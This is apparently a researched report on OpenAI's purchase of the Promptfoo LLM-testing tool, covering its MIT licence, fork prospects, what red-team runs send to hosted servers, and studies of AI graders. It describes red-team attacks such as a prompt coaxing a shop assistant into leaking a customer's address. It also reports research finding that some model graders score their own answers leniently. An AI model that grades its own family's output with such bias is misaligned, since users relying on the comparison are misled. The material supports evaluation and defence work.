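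Switching tools may not remove OpenAI from the process. In Langfuse's guide, the sample code that replaces Promptfoo's grader sends each answer to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A company worried about conflicts of interest would have to replace that model too. It could also keep Promptfoo, run a sample of the same tests in a second tool with a grader from another developer, and examine the cases where the results differ. That would take much less work than a full move, and Langfuse says its tool can run alongside Promptfoo.

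## What the MIT licence does and does not secure

A company that distrusts OpenAI but doesn't want to change tools has the right under the MIT licence to keep using the copy of Promptfoo it already has. The licence is 171 words long, and the lawyer Kyle Mitchell goes through it in *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016).

### The permission and its one condition

The licence gives permission to "any person obtaining a copy" of the software, so users need no account or approval. They may use, copy, change, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the code. Mitchell thinks the most important words for users are "to deal in the Software without restriction", because a court would see that the authors meant them to be broad. Anthropic may run Promptfoo, alter it or build a product on it under the same terms as anyone else.

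In return, anyone who passes on the code, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. They don't have to publish their changes, and they can sell the program without its source code. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) are stricter. People who distribute a changed version of a GPL program must release it under the GPL too.

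The rest of the licence protects the authors, who supply the software "as is", with no warranty, and accept no liability for any harm it causes. Courts tend to read such exclusions narrowly, according to Mitchell, but a user still has very little to rely on if a grader passes a bad answer or a scan misses a weakness. A user who found that Promptfoo favoured OpenAI's models could accuse the founders of breaking their promises, but not of breaching the licence.

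The licence doesn't entitle any model developer to support in the tool. Promptfoo warns in its contributing guide that it may decline a new provider or remove one that stops meeting its criteria. The criteria are reasonable and include lawful access to the models, an identifiable operator and a clear policy on data. Anthropic and Google would have no trouble meeting them.

### Could OpenAI withdraw the permission?

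The MIT licence has no clause on revoking the permissions it grants. This worries some people because the general legal rule is that whoever gives a licence can revoke it at any time. But Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"*, argues that open-source licences nearly always arise from contracts, which one side can't cancel at will. Lawyers still debate whether public licences are contracts at all. Even if they aren't, other rules can protect people who reasonably relied on an assurance.

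Mitchell and the colleagues he consulted concluded that taking back an MIT licence is "probably hard or even practically impossible". One practical difficulty is that nobody can track down every copy of a popular program. When the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, discussed a proposed "Irrevocable MIT License", another lawyer, McCoy Smith (2025), wrote in *License Review Submission* that an owner can't revoke earlier terms for people who received the software under them.

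The proposed licence would also have stopped owners from removing software from public repositories to limit access to it. Berkus (2025) quoted the lawyer Pamela Chestek's objection that nobody should have to maintain a copy of a program forever. The ordinary MIT licence has no such rule, so OpenAI could delete Promptfoo's repository without breaching the licence, and anyone with a copy could republish the code.

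Mitchell still thinks withdrawal may be more practical than lawyers assume, because people now get most of their software from a few central sites. He also wonders whether a large company will one day send a competitor a revocation notice, "if only to force a delay". A fork backed by Anthropic or Google would be an obvious target, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has considered this. A fork of software under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, would be safer because its copyright permission is expressly irrevocable.

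### Patents, the name and later versions

A person who has permission to copy some code can still infringe a patent by using it. The MIT licence doesn't contain the word "patent", and lawyers disagree about whether its permission covers patents. Mitchell finds it unclear. Scott Peterson of the software company Red Hat argues in *Why so little love for the patent grant in the MIT License?* that it does, because an owner who lets people use software "without restriction" can't then bring a patent claim against them for using it. He adds that the question matters little in practice, because in more than 20 years he had seen no sign that people who contributed MIT code expected to charge patent fees later.

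Peterson analyses only American law. In a set of slides, the lawyer Heather Meeker argues more cautiously that releasing code can limit the owner's ability to enforce patents, whether or not the licence mentions them. For Promptfoo, the uncertainty would matter most if OpenAI patented a new testing method and kept it out of the free tool. Even on Peterson's reading, the permission would probably not cover a method that OpenAI had never released under the licence.

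The MIT licence also does not cover trademarks. Someone who copies the code gets no clear right to call their version Promptfoo, and OpenAI would have good reason to object if a competing tool used the name.

The biggest gap is that the licence doesn't secure the terms of later versions. Mitchell points out that no common open-source licence contains a promise to keep working on a project, let alone on the same terms. OpenAI can therefore choose new terms for each release, which is called relicensing, and the only safeguard is its public promise to keep the current licence. Relicensing doesn't cancel the terms of earlier releases, so if OpenAI announced new terms for an old version, users could choose between those and the MIT licence.

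### Who owns the outside contributions

Relicensing can be difficult when many people own parts of the code. Under American law, employers own the copyright in what their employees write for them, so the company behind Promptfoo presumably owns most of the tool, and OpenAI owns the company. The package file of an older version lists Ian Webster as the author. That doesn't settle who holds the copyright, but he presumably transferred any rights he had to the company he founded.

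Outside contributors own the copyright in their own work. Some project owners ask them to sign an agreement that gives the owner extra rights, or even full ownership. Promptfoo's contributing guide includes no such step and allows anyone to submit a change. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, which checks repositories for standard files, found neither a contributor agreement nor a Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that some projects use to document where their code came from.

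Mitchell warned in 2016 that American law has no rule that automatically puts a submitted change under a project's existing licence. GitHub later tried to supply such a rule by changing its terms of service. If that change is legally effective, Promptfoo's contributors have licensed their code to everyone under the MIT licence.

The MIT licence gives OpenAI the same rights as everyone else. If an outside developer adds support for a new Gemini feature, OpenAI may put that code into a closed product and sell it without asking the developer, provided it includes the developer's copyright notice and the MIT text. Mitchell (2022), in *Switching Open Software Terms*, calls it completely normal for a company to list its own terms and the older ones together in one licence file. He was discussing fullpage.js, a tool for building websites. Its developer, Álvaro Trigo, later moved it from the MIT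 licence to the GPL and charged customers who didn't want to follow the GPL's rules. Mitchell saw no legal problem with this.

The lack of a contributor agreement doesn't protect users against relicensing, because the MIT licence already lets OpenAI use contributors' code in a closed version. It would protect them under a copyleft licence, because OpenAI would then need the consent of every contributor whose code it wanted to keep in that version. The MIT licence also lets other companies, such as Google, use everything OpenAI's engineers write for the free tool in closed products of their own.

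### If OpenAI closed the next version

Suppose OpenAI releases the next version of Promptfoo in January 2027 without source code, under terms that forbid copying. The online shop from the kettle example could still run the last MIT-licensed version, change it, and give it to other shops.

If a later release were closed, a user who wanted to stay on the open version would have to avoid installing the new one by accident. Promptfoo's README suggests a command that fetches the latest release each time it runs. In April 2026, Promptfoo had about 228,000 downloads a week from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and automated systems probably made many of them. A system that always fetches the latest release would switch to the closed version unless somebody set it to stay on the old one.

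The old version would also become less useful. Mitchell notes that a change of licence has more effect as old versions develop bugs, security holes and compatibility problems. With Promptfoo this could happen quickly. If Anthropic changed the format of Claude's responses in March, somebody would have to update the adapter, the code that connects Promptfoo to a provider. Until then the shop might have to leave Claude out of its comparison.

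Maria would still own her Gemini code and could give it to a fork or a rival tool. She couldn't make OpenAI remove it from the closed version, although she might have a copyright claim if OpenAI left out her notice. Neither she nor the shop could copy OpenAI's improvements, so a fork would have to write its own.

### What a fork would have to replace

Promptfoo had 1,947 forks on GitHub in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. GitHub calls any personal copy of a repository a fork, and Promptfoo tells people in its contributing guide to make one before they submit a change. Most of the forks are presumably copies made for that purpose, not rival projects.

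A serious fork would start with all the code but would need a new name. Promptfoo distributes the tool through the package managers npm, Homebrew and pip, so the fork would need a new listing on each. Existing instructions, courses and scripts would still lead to OpenAI's version. The fork would also have to rebuild or do without the functions that run on OpenAI's servers.

Experienced people would be harder to replace. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo* lists 24 changes in version 0.118.3, released around September 2025. Two were by first-time contributors and two by automated programs. Five accounts made the other 20, and at least four of them match the names of founders or engineers on Promptfoo's *Authors* page. One release is a small sample, but the notes for the releases just before it show a similar pattern. The hundreds of contributors in Promptfoo's published totals evidently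 did much less of the work than its staff.

Promptfoo published 411 versions on npm between May 2023 and May 2026, more than two a week. A fork could release less often, but someone would still have to handle security reports and update its dependencies.

Some adapters would take a fork more work than others. Many services accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's, and according to Promptfoo's guide, users can connect to these by changing an address in the settings. A fork would need almost no work to support them. Services with their own formats or login methods need dedicated code, which somebody has to revise when the service changes.

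A fork would take much less work to maintain while OpenAI still released Promptfoo under the MIT licence. Its maintainers could copy each new version and change only what they disliked, such as the default grader. But users can already choose a different grader in their settings, so few would need a fork for that. If OpenAI had neglected a test or an adapter for a rival's model, the fork's maintainers would have to do that work themselves.

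### Terraform and Redis

Two companies have recently done roughly what the hypothetical describes, and other people forked their projects within weeks. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) examined who wrote the code before and after each change.

HashiCorp's Terraform lets engineers set up cloud servers and networks by describing them in files. On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp moved it from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source licence with limited copyleft, to the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use by competitors. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change. When it didn't, a group of companies launched a fork called OpenTofu on 25 August under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

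Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for speed. The company behind it, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that the project would always remain under the BSD licence, which is permissive like the MIT licence. On 20 March 2024 the company moved new versions to two licences that don't count as open source. It complained that cloud companies were making money from the software while it struggled to pay for development. Eight days later, outside contributors backed by their employers started a fork called Valkey, also under the Linux Foundation.

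| | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contributors in the year before relicensing | 21 from HashiCorp, 2 from outside | 6 from Redis, 12 from outside |
| Time from relicensing to fork | 15 days | 8 days |
| Contributors to the fork | 31 people from 11 organisations in the first year | 29 people from 10 companies in the first six months |
| How many had worked on the original | None | 18 |

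HashiCorp's staff wrote 93% of the lines added to Terraform in the year before the company dropped its open-source licence, so the change hardly affected who developed it. Within six months of its own licence change, Redis lost every outside contributor who had made at least five changes to the code, and most of them moved to Valkey.

OpenTofu had to start with people who were new to the code. It succeeded, but many more organisations signed the manifesto than did the work. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote 55% of the lines added in the first year. Spacelift had a business to protect, because it sells a service for managing tools such as Terraform. Valkey's contributors included staff from Amazon and Google, which sell Redis-compatible databases to cloud customers.

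Redis partly reversed its decision in May 2025, when it added the AGPL as a third licence option from version 8. The AGPL is an open-source licence, but unlike the BSD licence, it requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Redis had kept its 2018 promise for about six years, and that promise was at least as firm as the one OpenAI has made about Promptfoo.

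### How forks fare

Lasting forks are rare. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to other licences since 2018, but found only five sustained forks, all of which followed licence changes by HashiCorp, Redis or the search company Elastic. The prediction that Promptfoo's community would "fork it fast" is therefore far from certain, though Promptfoo may be more popular than some of the projects that nobody forked.

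Who runs a fork also affects who contributes to it. Amazon created OpenSearch in 2021 after Elastic relicensed its search software, and Amazon's regular contributors still wrote 63% of the added lines in the year to September 2024. OpenTofu and Valkey, which began under a neutral foundation, attracted work from a wider range of organisations. Foster thought it was too early to say which projects would have long-term success. The study counted code changes rather than users, so it can't show how many customers moved.

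A fork can replace the original project. In 2004 the developers of XFree86, which drew windows on Linux screens, changed its licence. Companies and programmers moved to a fork called X.Org, and development of XFree86 stopped.

Wider research gives no simple rule for how a licence affects development. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) found that after projects moved from restrictive to permissive licences, activity fell among those written in C but rose among those in Python. If OpenAI closed Promptfoo, it would be moving in the opposite direction.

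Relicensing may not help the owner much either. Foster cites a study by the analyst firm RedMonk that found no evidence of better financial results at companies that had relicensed. Elastic restored an open-source option in August 2024, and Redis did the same nine months later.

### How Promptfoo differs

HashiCorp and Redis sold products built around the software they relicensed, and wanted to stop competitors from profiting from it. OpenAI makes its money elsewhere, so it has less to gain from relicensing Promptfoo. But it also depends less on the free tool's success, and could let the tool decline without changing the MIT licence.

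Promptfoo has few regular developers, which makes it look more like Terraform than Redis. A fork would probably begin with people who had to learn the code, as OpenTofu did, and it would need a sponsor with a strong reason to pay them. There is no obvious candidate. Anthropic and Google can afford it and want fair comparisons, but a fork that either of them controlled would have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's version, unless they shared control through a foundation. Companies that sell competing test tools could instead copy the parts they wanted into their own products, which the MIT licence allows.

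Terraform's and Redis's users also had a clear event to organise around, because the terms changed on a known day and they could see at once what they had lost. If Promptfoo slowly neglected rival models, its users would have no such date.

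## Which parts of Promptfoo depend on its owner's servers

A fork of Promptfoo would have to replace the hosted service or do without it. Losing the service would hardly affect people who only compare models, but those who use Promptfoo for red teaming would lose most of the ready-made tests.

In the kettle comparison, the developer's machine contacts the three models and the grader directly. According to Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026), the company cannot access these requests or responses unless the user grants access. A user could do this by sharing results online or by turning on a feature that simulates a customer in a longer conversation.

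### The three steps of a red-team run

Red teaming relies on the hosted service much more. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* divides a run into three steps: writing hostile inputs tailored to the application, sending them to the target, and grading the responses. The user's machine always sends the inputs, but the writing and grading can happen through the user's own model account or on Promptfoo's servers.

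If Promptfoo finds an OpenAI access key, or a usable login to ChatGPT through Codex, it uses the user's OpenAI account to write and grade the tests that don't require the hosted service. Otherwise, it uses the hosted service for those tests too. When it writes tests, the service receives the application's stated purpose, the chosen tests with their settings, and the user's email address. When it grades them, it receives the prompt, the target's response, and the grading criteria.

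One command, for tests that involve documents, uploads their complete contents to Promptfoo's servers even when the user has an OpenAI key. The forms for setting up a target also send whatever the user types into them, including web addresses and login details, and Promptfoo warns people not to enter real secrets there. According to Promptfoo's *Security Policy*, some multi-message tests may send the conversation so far, because the service needs it to write the next message. Access keys that the user stores in the machine's own settings are not sent.

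Promptfoo's servers may generate tests even when the user has an OpenAI key and the tests don't require the hosted service. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* explains that users logged in to Promptfoo Cloud, the company's online platform, get hosted generation by default.

By default, a user without a key sends test material to Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, and a user with a key sends some of it to OpenAI itself. The terms are clearer for users with a key, because OpenAI requires an organisation's owner to opt in before the organisation can share its data for training.

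### Tests that need the hosted service

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 types of test and marks 115 of them (73%) as using the hosted service in the free version.

| Category | Types of test | Marked as hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | 14 | 8 |
| Compliance and legal | 42 | 38 |
| Security and access control | 58 | 43 |
| Trust and safety | 30 | 26 |
| Published datasets | 11 | 0 |
| Custom | 2 | 0 |
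| Total | 157 | 115 |

Nearly all the tests for harmful content are hosted, as are all the tests for bias, coding agents, medicine, finance, insurance, pharmacy, telecoms and property. Without the hosted service, users can still run the published datasets, tests of their own rules, and most tests for leaks of personal data.

The total is approximate because some entries bundle others and Promptfoo's pages are inconsistent. According to the data-handling page, e-commerce tests are available only through the hosted service, but the list doesn't mark any of the four that way. An online shop that wanted to run them privately would have to try them to find out whether it could.

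Promptfoo also has "strategies", which change how a test reaches the target. Nine of these need the hosted service, including two of the three that a scan uses by default. Without the service, a default scan sends only the plain version of each test.

One likely reason for the dependence is that commercial models often refuse to write harmful text, even for a test. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* also claims that hosted generation produces "significantly better attacks than local models", but that grading works well locally. Promptfoo gives no figures for either claim and has an interest in the first. The difference is still plausible, since the company has spent years writing attacks, while grading is closer to what general-purpose models already do.

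### An example with a Claude application

Suppose the online shop has built its customer assistant on Claude. The shop has an Anthropic key but no OpenAI key or Codex login. In Promptfoo's settings, it describes the assistant's purpose as answering questions about orders, accepting returns for 30 days, and never revealing one customer's details to another.

The shop first runs a scan with the default settings. Promptfoo sends the description, the list of tests and the developer's email address to the hosted service, which writes a message asking for another customer's address. The shop's machine passes the message to the assistant, which calls Claude with the shop's own key. Promptfoo then sends the message, the answer and the grading criteria to the hosted service, where the grader records a failure if the assistant gave the address away.

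OpenAI's subsidiary could now hold a description of the shop's product and an example of a Claude application leaking data. If the shop ran the scan on real records, the subsidiary could also hold a customer's address. Promptfoo's list of what it sends by default doesn't include the name of the target's model, but its security policy allows hosted features to receive that name. A single leak would be of little use to OpenAI, but results from hundreds of companies could give it the commercial information that critics of the sale worry about. Nothing in the documentation indicates that OpenAI collects results for this purpose.

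The shop then sets a Claude model as its grader and turns off hosted generation. Claude now writes and grades the tests, so the material goes to Anthropic. Promptfoo's servers should receive only usage statistics if the shop avoids the set-up forms and the sharing features.

A shop needs to change both settings because Promptfoo's instructions conflict. Two pages say the grader setting also controls which model writes the attacks, but *Configuring Inference* says it controls only grading. A shop that changed only the grader setting might still be sending its description to the hosted service.

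In the second set-up, the shop loses 115 types of test, many of which it would never have needed. Of these, 48 are for regulated industries such as finance and medicine, and 15 are for coding agents. The other 52 could matter to a shop, and include tests for bias, for insults, and for whether the assistant recommends a competitor. The shop could still look for the leaked address, because most tests for personal data work without the hosted service.

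Another problem with using Claude to write the attacks is that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases, according to Promptfoo, which recommends "the default OpenAI provider" instead. If the shop's live assistant used the same Anthropic account, the shop could lose the assistant too. A model on the shop's own computer would avoid this risk, but Promptfoo describes the quality of local generation as generally low for most models.

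The shop could also keep hosted generation and do only the grading itself. It would then keep every test and send less to Promptfoo.

| | Default settings | Own grader, hosted generation on | Own grader, hosted generation off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | Promptfoo | Promptfoo | Claude |
| Who grades the responses | Promptfoo | Claude | Claude |
| What Promptfoo can receive, besides usage statistics | Purpose, settings, email address, prompts, responses, criteria | Purpose, settings, email address; responses in some longer tests | Nothing, if the shop avoids other hosted features |
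| Types of test lost | None | None | About 115 of 157 |

The option in the middle column seems the best compromise for a company that mainly wants to keep its failures private. The company still has to exclude the longer tests that send responses back to the service.

### Usage statistics and the off switch

Promptfoo collects usage statistics, or telemetry, from ordinary evals as well as red teaming. Promptfoo's *Telemetry* explains that the software reports each command a user runs and each type of check, such as an exact match or a grader. In red teaming, it also reports the types of test. It sends the user's email address if the address is in Promptfoo's local settings. It does not send prompts, model outputs, test cases, access keys or full configuration files.

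OpenAI could learn from an email address in the telemetry that someone at a particular bank was testing an AI application for bias, but it could not learn the results. One setting turns telemetry off, though the message recording that choice may also contain the user's email address, according to the security policy.

The switch that turns off hosted generation is also limited. Promptfoo warns that it is "not a network isolation guarantee", because telemetry, account and licence checks, sharing, and some requests from the set-up pages keep running. If one of these switches failed and data went to Promptfoo's own servers, the company would usually treat it as a product or privacy bug rather than a security vulnerability, so its target of fixing the most serious vulnerabilities within 14 days would presumably not apply.

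A company that needs certainty should control the connection itself. Promptfoo's *Remote Generation Errors* says that some corporate firewalls already block the hosted service because it produces potentially harmful text. The shop could go further and let its test computer contact only Anthropic and the shop's own systems, so that it would not have to rely on Promptfoo's switches or Promptfoo's descriptions of them.

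### Does Promptfoo run "100% locally"?

Promptfoo claims in its README that "LLM evals run 100% locally - your prompts never leave your machine". The first half fairly describes where the software runs, but the second is wrong for anyone who tests a commercial model, because the prompts have to be sent to a provider such as Anthropic or Google. Promptfoo presumably means that they don't pass through its own servers on the way.

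The claim was broader in a 2025 Promptfoo README, which included "Runs 100% locally" without limiting it to evals, although the default red-teaming setup already sent material to the hosted service. The newer wording is more accurate, but a reader could easily miss that it excludes red teaming.

In August 2025, Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* gave an equally confident "No" to the questions of whether Promptfoo forwarded calls to an intermediate server and whether it collected personally identifiable information. It said Promptfoo stored users' inputs and outputs only when they ran the share command, and it listed settings to "disable all outbound network requests". Promptfoo now says that its telemetry includes email addresses and warns that the off switch doesn't isolate a machine from the network. The data-handling page and the security policy are more reliable guides than the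 README to what leaves a user's computer.

### What the privacy terms leave open

Promptfoo tells users of its free red-teaming tool that its privacy policy covers them. But the policy applies to people who use Promptfoo for "personal, family or household purposes" and excludes business customers and individuals who represent businesses, so it may not protect a developer who uses the tool at work. Promptfoo last updated the policy on 13 March 2026, four days after OpenAI announced the purchase.

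Promptfoo says that it processes personal information for business customers at their direction. Enterprise customers presumably have contracts that specify this. A company that uses the free version may have no contract, and the notice refers to "any applicable terms of service" without identifying them.

Even for the people it covers, the notice is vague about what happens to test material:

- **Retention.** Promptfoo keeps results that a user shares online for two weeks. It gives no period for the prompts and responses that it receives for generation or grading.
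- **Training.** The notice doesn't mention training models. It allows Promptfoo to use personal information to improve its services and for "internal research and development", and to use information for any purpose once it no longer identifies anyone. These terms are broad enough that they don't rule training out.
- **Sharing with OpenAI.** Promptfoo may disclose personal information to "affiliates or others in our corporate group", which now includes OpenAI. It also promises not to sell or trade data with outside parties, but OpenAI is no longer an outside party.

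Such clauses are common in privacy notices, and they don't show that Promptfoo passes anything to OpenAI. They also apply only to personal information. The shop's instructions to its assistant and most of the assistant's mistakes contain no personal information, so the notice doesn't restrict what Promptfoo can do with them.

OpenAI could settle most of this with a short public commitment. It could set a date for deleting test material, promise not to train models on it, and bar the staff who develop or sell OpenAI's models from seeing it.

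### Paying for isolation

Promptfoo promises complete isolation only for the On-Premise version of its paid platform. A dedicated program inside the customer's network runs the scans, and the customer hosts the models for all the tests, so the customer can keep the 115 hosted tests without sending data to Promptfoo or any other outside server. Promptfoo's comparison of the versions shows that the ordinary Enterprise plan doesn't offer this.

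Users can also install a free Promptfoo server on their own machines, but it is much more limited. Promptfoo describes it as a place to store and share evals and doesn't recommend it for production use. It would let the shop's staff look at results together without uploading them, but it wouldn't replace the hosted tests.

A company that wants both privacy and the full set of tests has to buy them from Promptfoo, OpenAI's subsidiary. The free version's monthly limit on probes applies even to users who supply their own model, although Promptfoo describes the limit as a way to keep access to its hosted models fair. Users who exceed the limit may lose access to the hosted service.

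### What was there before the sale

This arrangement predates OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo. Promptfoo announced its on-premises version in August 2024, and its programmers were already adding code to run attack strategies remotely that September. In a 2025 copy of Webster's code, automated tests check that the software doesn't use hosted generation by default when it finds an OpenAI key. The hosted service had the same web address then as it does now. Telemetry and the two-week storage of shared results were in place by August 2025.

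The sale changed who controls the service and who can use the data sent to it. Before March 2026, a company without an OpenAI key sent its test material by default to a start-up that had no financial stake in whether the company chose Claude or GPT. The material now goes by default to a subsidiary of OpenAI, which sells GPT.

OpenAI can also change the hosted tests without publishing any code. It could improve them, charge for them or shut them down without breaking the promise about the MIT licence. Users have some protection because Promptfoo saves the generated tests in a readable file. They can rerun these tests with their own grader even if the hosted service closes, although old attacks will gradually become less useful against new models.

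The saved files would also help someone look for bias. To check whether the service wrote harsher tests for Claude applications than for GPT applications, a researcher could submit the same purpose and settings for both and compare the files. Bias would be harder to detect in tests that adapt to the target's responses, because two models would lead to different conversations even if the service treated them fairly.

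## Whether the choice of grader can favour one developer's models

Even if every model receives the same tests, the grader can determine which one ranks first. In the kettle example, Google's model finished behind OpenAI's because the grader did not count shop credit as a refund. Such judgements do little harm to a comparison if they affect all models equally, but they distort it if the grader scores models from its own family more leniently.

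Recent research suggests that some graders, including several of OpenAI's, favour a particular developer's models. The size of the effect varies widely between tasks, and some careful studies have found little or none.

### Which checks need a grader

Besides matching exact text, ordinary code can check that an output is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) or calculate the cost of a response. Promptfoo's user guide *LLM as a Judge* recommends code checks wherever the format has to be exact. A developer who needs only code checks can ignore self-preference.

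Promptfoo's general-purpose check for rules in plain English, like the one about the broken kettle, is llm-rubric. The grader returns a reason, a score from 0 to 1, and a pass or fail. The pass or fail decides the result unless the user sets a minimum score. Another check, select-best, shows the grader several outputs together and asks it to choose the best one.

A few checks rely on OpenAI whichever model the user is testing. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, the moderation check uses OpenAI's moderation service to detect unsafe content, and two others use grading instructions that OpenAI has published. The instructions are fairly harmless, because anyone can read them and another company's model can follow them. The moderation service matters more, since OpenAI decides what it flags. This dependence predates the sale, as a 2025 copy of Webster's code already used OpenAI's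 moderation provider by default.

### How Promptfoo picks a grader

If the user doesn't name a grader, Promptfoo chooses one according to the access keys and logins it finds on the machine. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* gives these defaults:

| Credentials | Default grader |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mistral | Latest version of Mistral Large |
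| Microsoft Azure | The customer's own GPT model |
| GitHub | GPT-5 |

The OpenAI entry seems out of date. Promptfoo lists GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader in the November 2026 version of its overview. The Google entry may be out of date too, since Google had released newer models by then.

A developer with only an Anthropic key gets Claude as the grader, but someone comparing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will usually have keys for all three. Promptfoo doesn't give a full order of priority, but it lists OpenAI first and describes GPT-5 as the default. Users comparing models from different developers most need a neutral grader, yet they will probably get an OpenAI model unless they change the setting. For red teaming, Promptfoo still named GPT-5 as the default in May 2026.

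A user can easily change the grader when starting an eval, in the settings for the whole test suite, or beside a single check. According to Promptfoo's documentation, if a user sets the model under test in a field that applies to every test and names no grader, that model also grades its own answers. In red teaming, the same field can override a grader chosen in the suite's settings.

Promptfoo's default grader was an OpenAI model long before the acquisition. An old version of its documentation, *Model-graded evals*, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gives GPT-4 as the default. GPT-4 was a common choice at the time, and OpenAI's models are still the most popular graders in studies that compare medical AI systems, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a contributor, MrFlounder (2025), proposed a code change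 so that grading would use the caller's choice "instead of defaulting to OpenAI", and marked the proposal as a draft the next day.

### Separating bias from better answers

A grader may rank its own model's answers first because they are the best. Early studies often counted how many times a grader chose its own answers, which made good models look biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to correct for this by comparing a grader's verdicts with those of three models from other developers, but those models could also be biased.

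Ansari and colleagues had different models grade the same answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, with the authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

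All eight graders favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows the results for the three American developers. The last column compares scores instead of ranks, and a negative number means the grader scored its own answers lower than the other graders did.

| Grader | Places closer to first | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
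| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but this is less suspect because the other graders also put it first. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of competing answers, although the panel as a whole put it fourth.

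GPT-5.6 Terra's negative score may reflect strict grading of every model's answers rather than bias against its own. Equal strictness wouldn't change the order of models in a Promptfoo comparison, where one grader marks them all. The ranks are therefore more informative, but they probably overstate the bias in a check like llm-rubric, where the grader marks one answer at a time. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that graders disagreed but not which were right.

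*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic method with four older families of freely available models. Graders judged answers from other models in their family, but never their own. Answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in their own family than from graders in other families. On a simpler measure, the Qwen grader looked strongly biased and the Yi grader almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. After correcting for answer quality, both had a bias of 7.6 points. The researchers also had people label some of the answers, and adjusting for those labels did not shrink the effect.

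### The closest test to Promptfoo's own check

No published study appears to have compared Promptfoo's graders across developers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest substitute because its graders gave yes-or-no verdicts on written rules, much as llm-rubric does. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

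The researchers could check some of their rules with code, such as a ban on commas or a requirement that a program pass a particular test. They could therefore count how often a grader wrongly passed an answer. They divided the rate of these errors for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 meant no self-preference.

For simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1. GPT-5's was 1.47, but the uncertainty range was about 0.5 to 2.5. For programming, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely made mistakes, judging 97% of the programming tests correctly.

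Strong models may also fail in ways that are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how difficult they were to grade, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest. Most of the strong graders still showed a smaller bias, but not the largest Qwen model, which was tougher on its own programs overall.

Another test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading rules written by people. Many of the rules involve opinion, so the majority vote of five graders served as the correct answer. After adjustment for its general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of over 4 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself a bonus of 1.5 points and GPT-5 a slightly larger one. The two Llama models showed no self-preference.

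On medical rules that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 as a grader was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's. This comparison is especially close to the choice a Promptfoo user faces.

The risk of bias also depends on the type of check. Pombal and colleagues found much more bias when graders compared two answers than when they judged each separately, although they did not run the comparisons with GPT-5 or Claude. This suggests that select-best, which compares answers, is riskier than llm-rubric, which judges each one separately. The order of the answers can also change the result of select-best, a problem unrelated to self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found that graders chose a different winner in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

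### Studies that found little or no bias

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier researchers had mistaken confusion for bias. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and may then choose its own wrong answer by guessing. The team repeated experiments from four earlier papers, replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the grader chose the replacement just as often, it was not favouring itself.

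This control removed about 90% of the self-preference that the original method measured. The remaining bias was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments. GPT-4 was about 20 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than those of other models. However, some larger models still favoured themselves, and nearly all the models were several generations old.

The objection is weaker against Pombal and colleagues, who already compared a grader's mistakes in judging its own failures with its mistakes in judging other models' failures. But it shows why a large bias estimate from an older study is a poor guide to the bias in a Promptfoo table.

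Writing style may explain some of what remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that removed style as a factor. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything similar scores.

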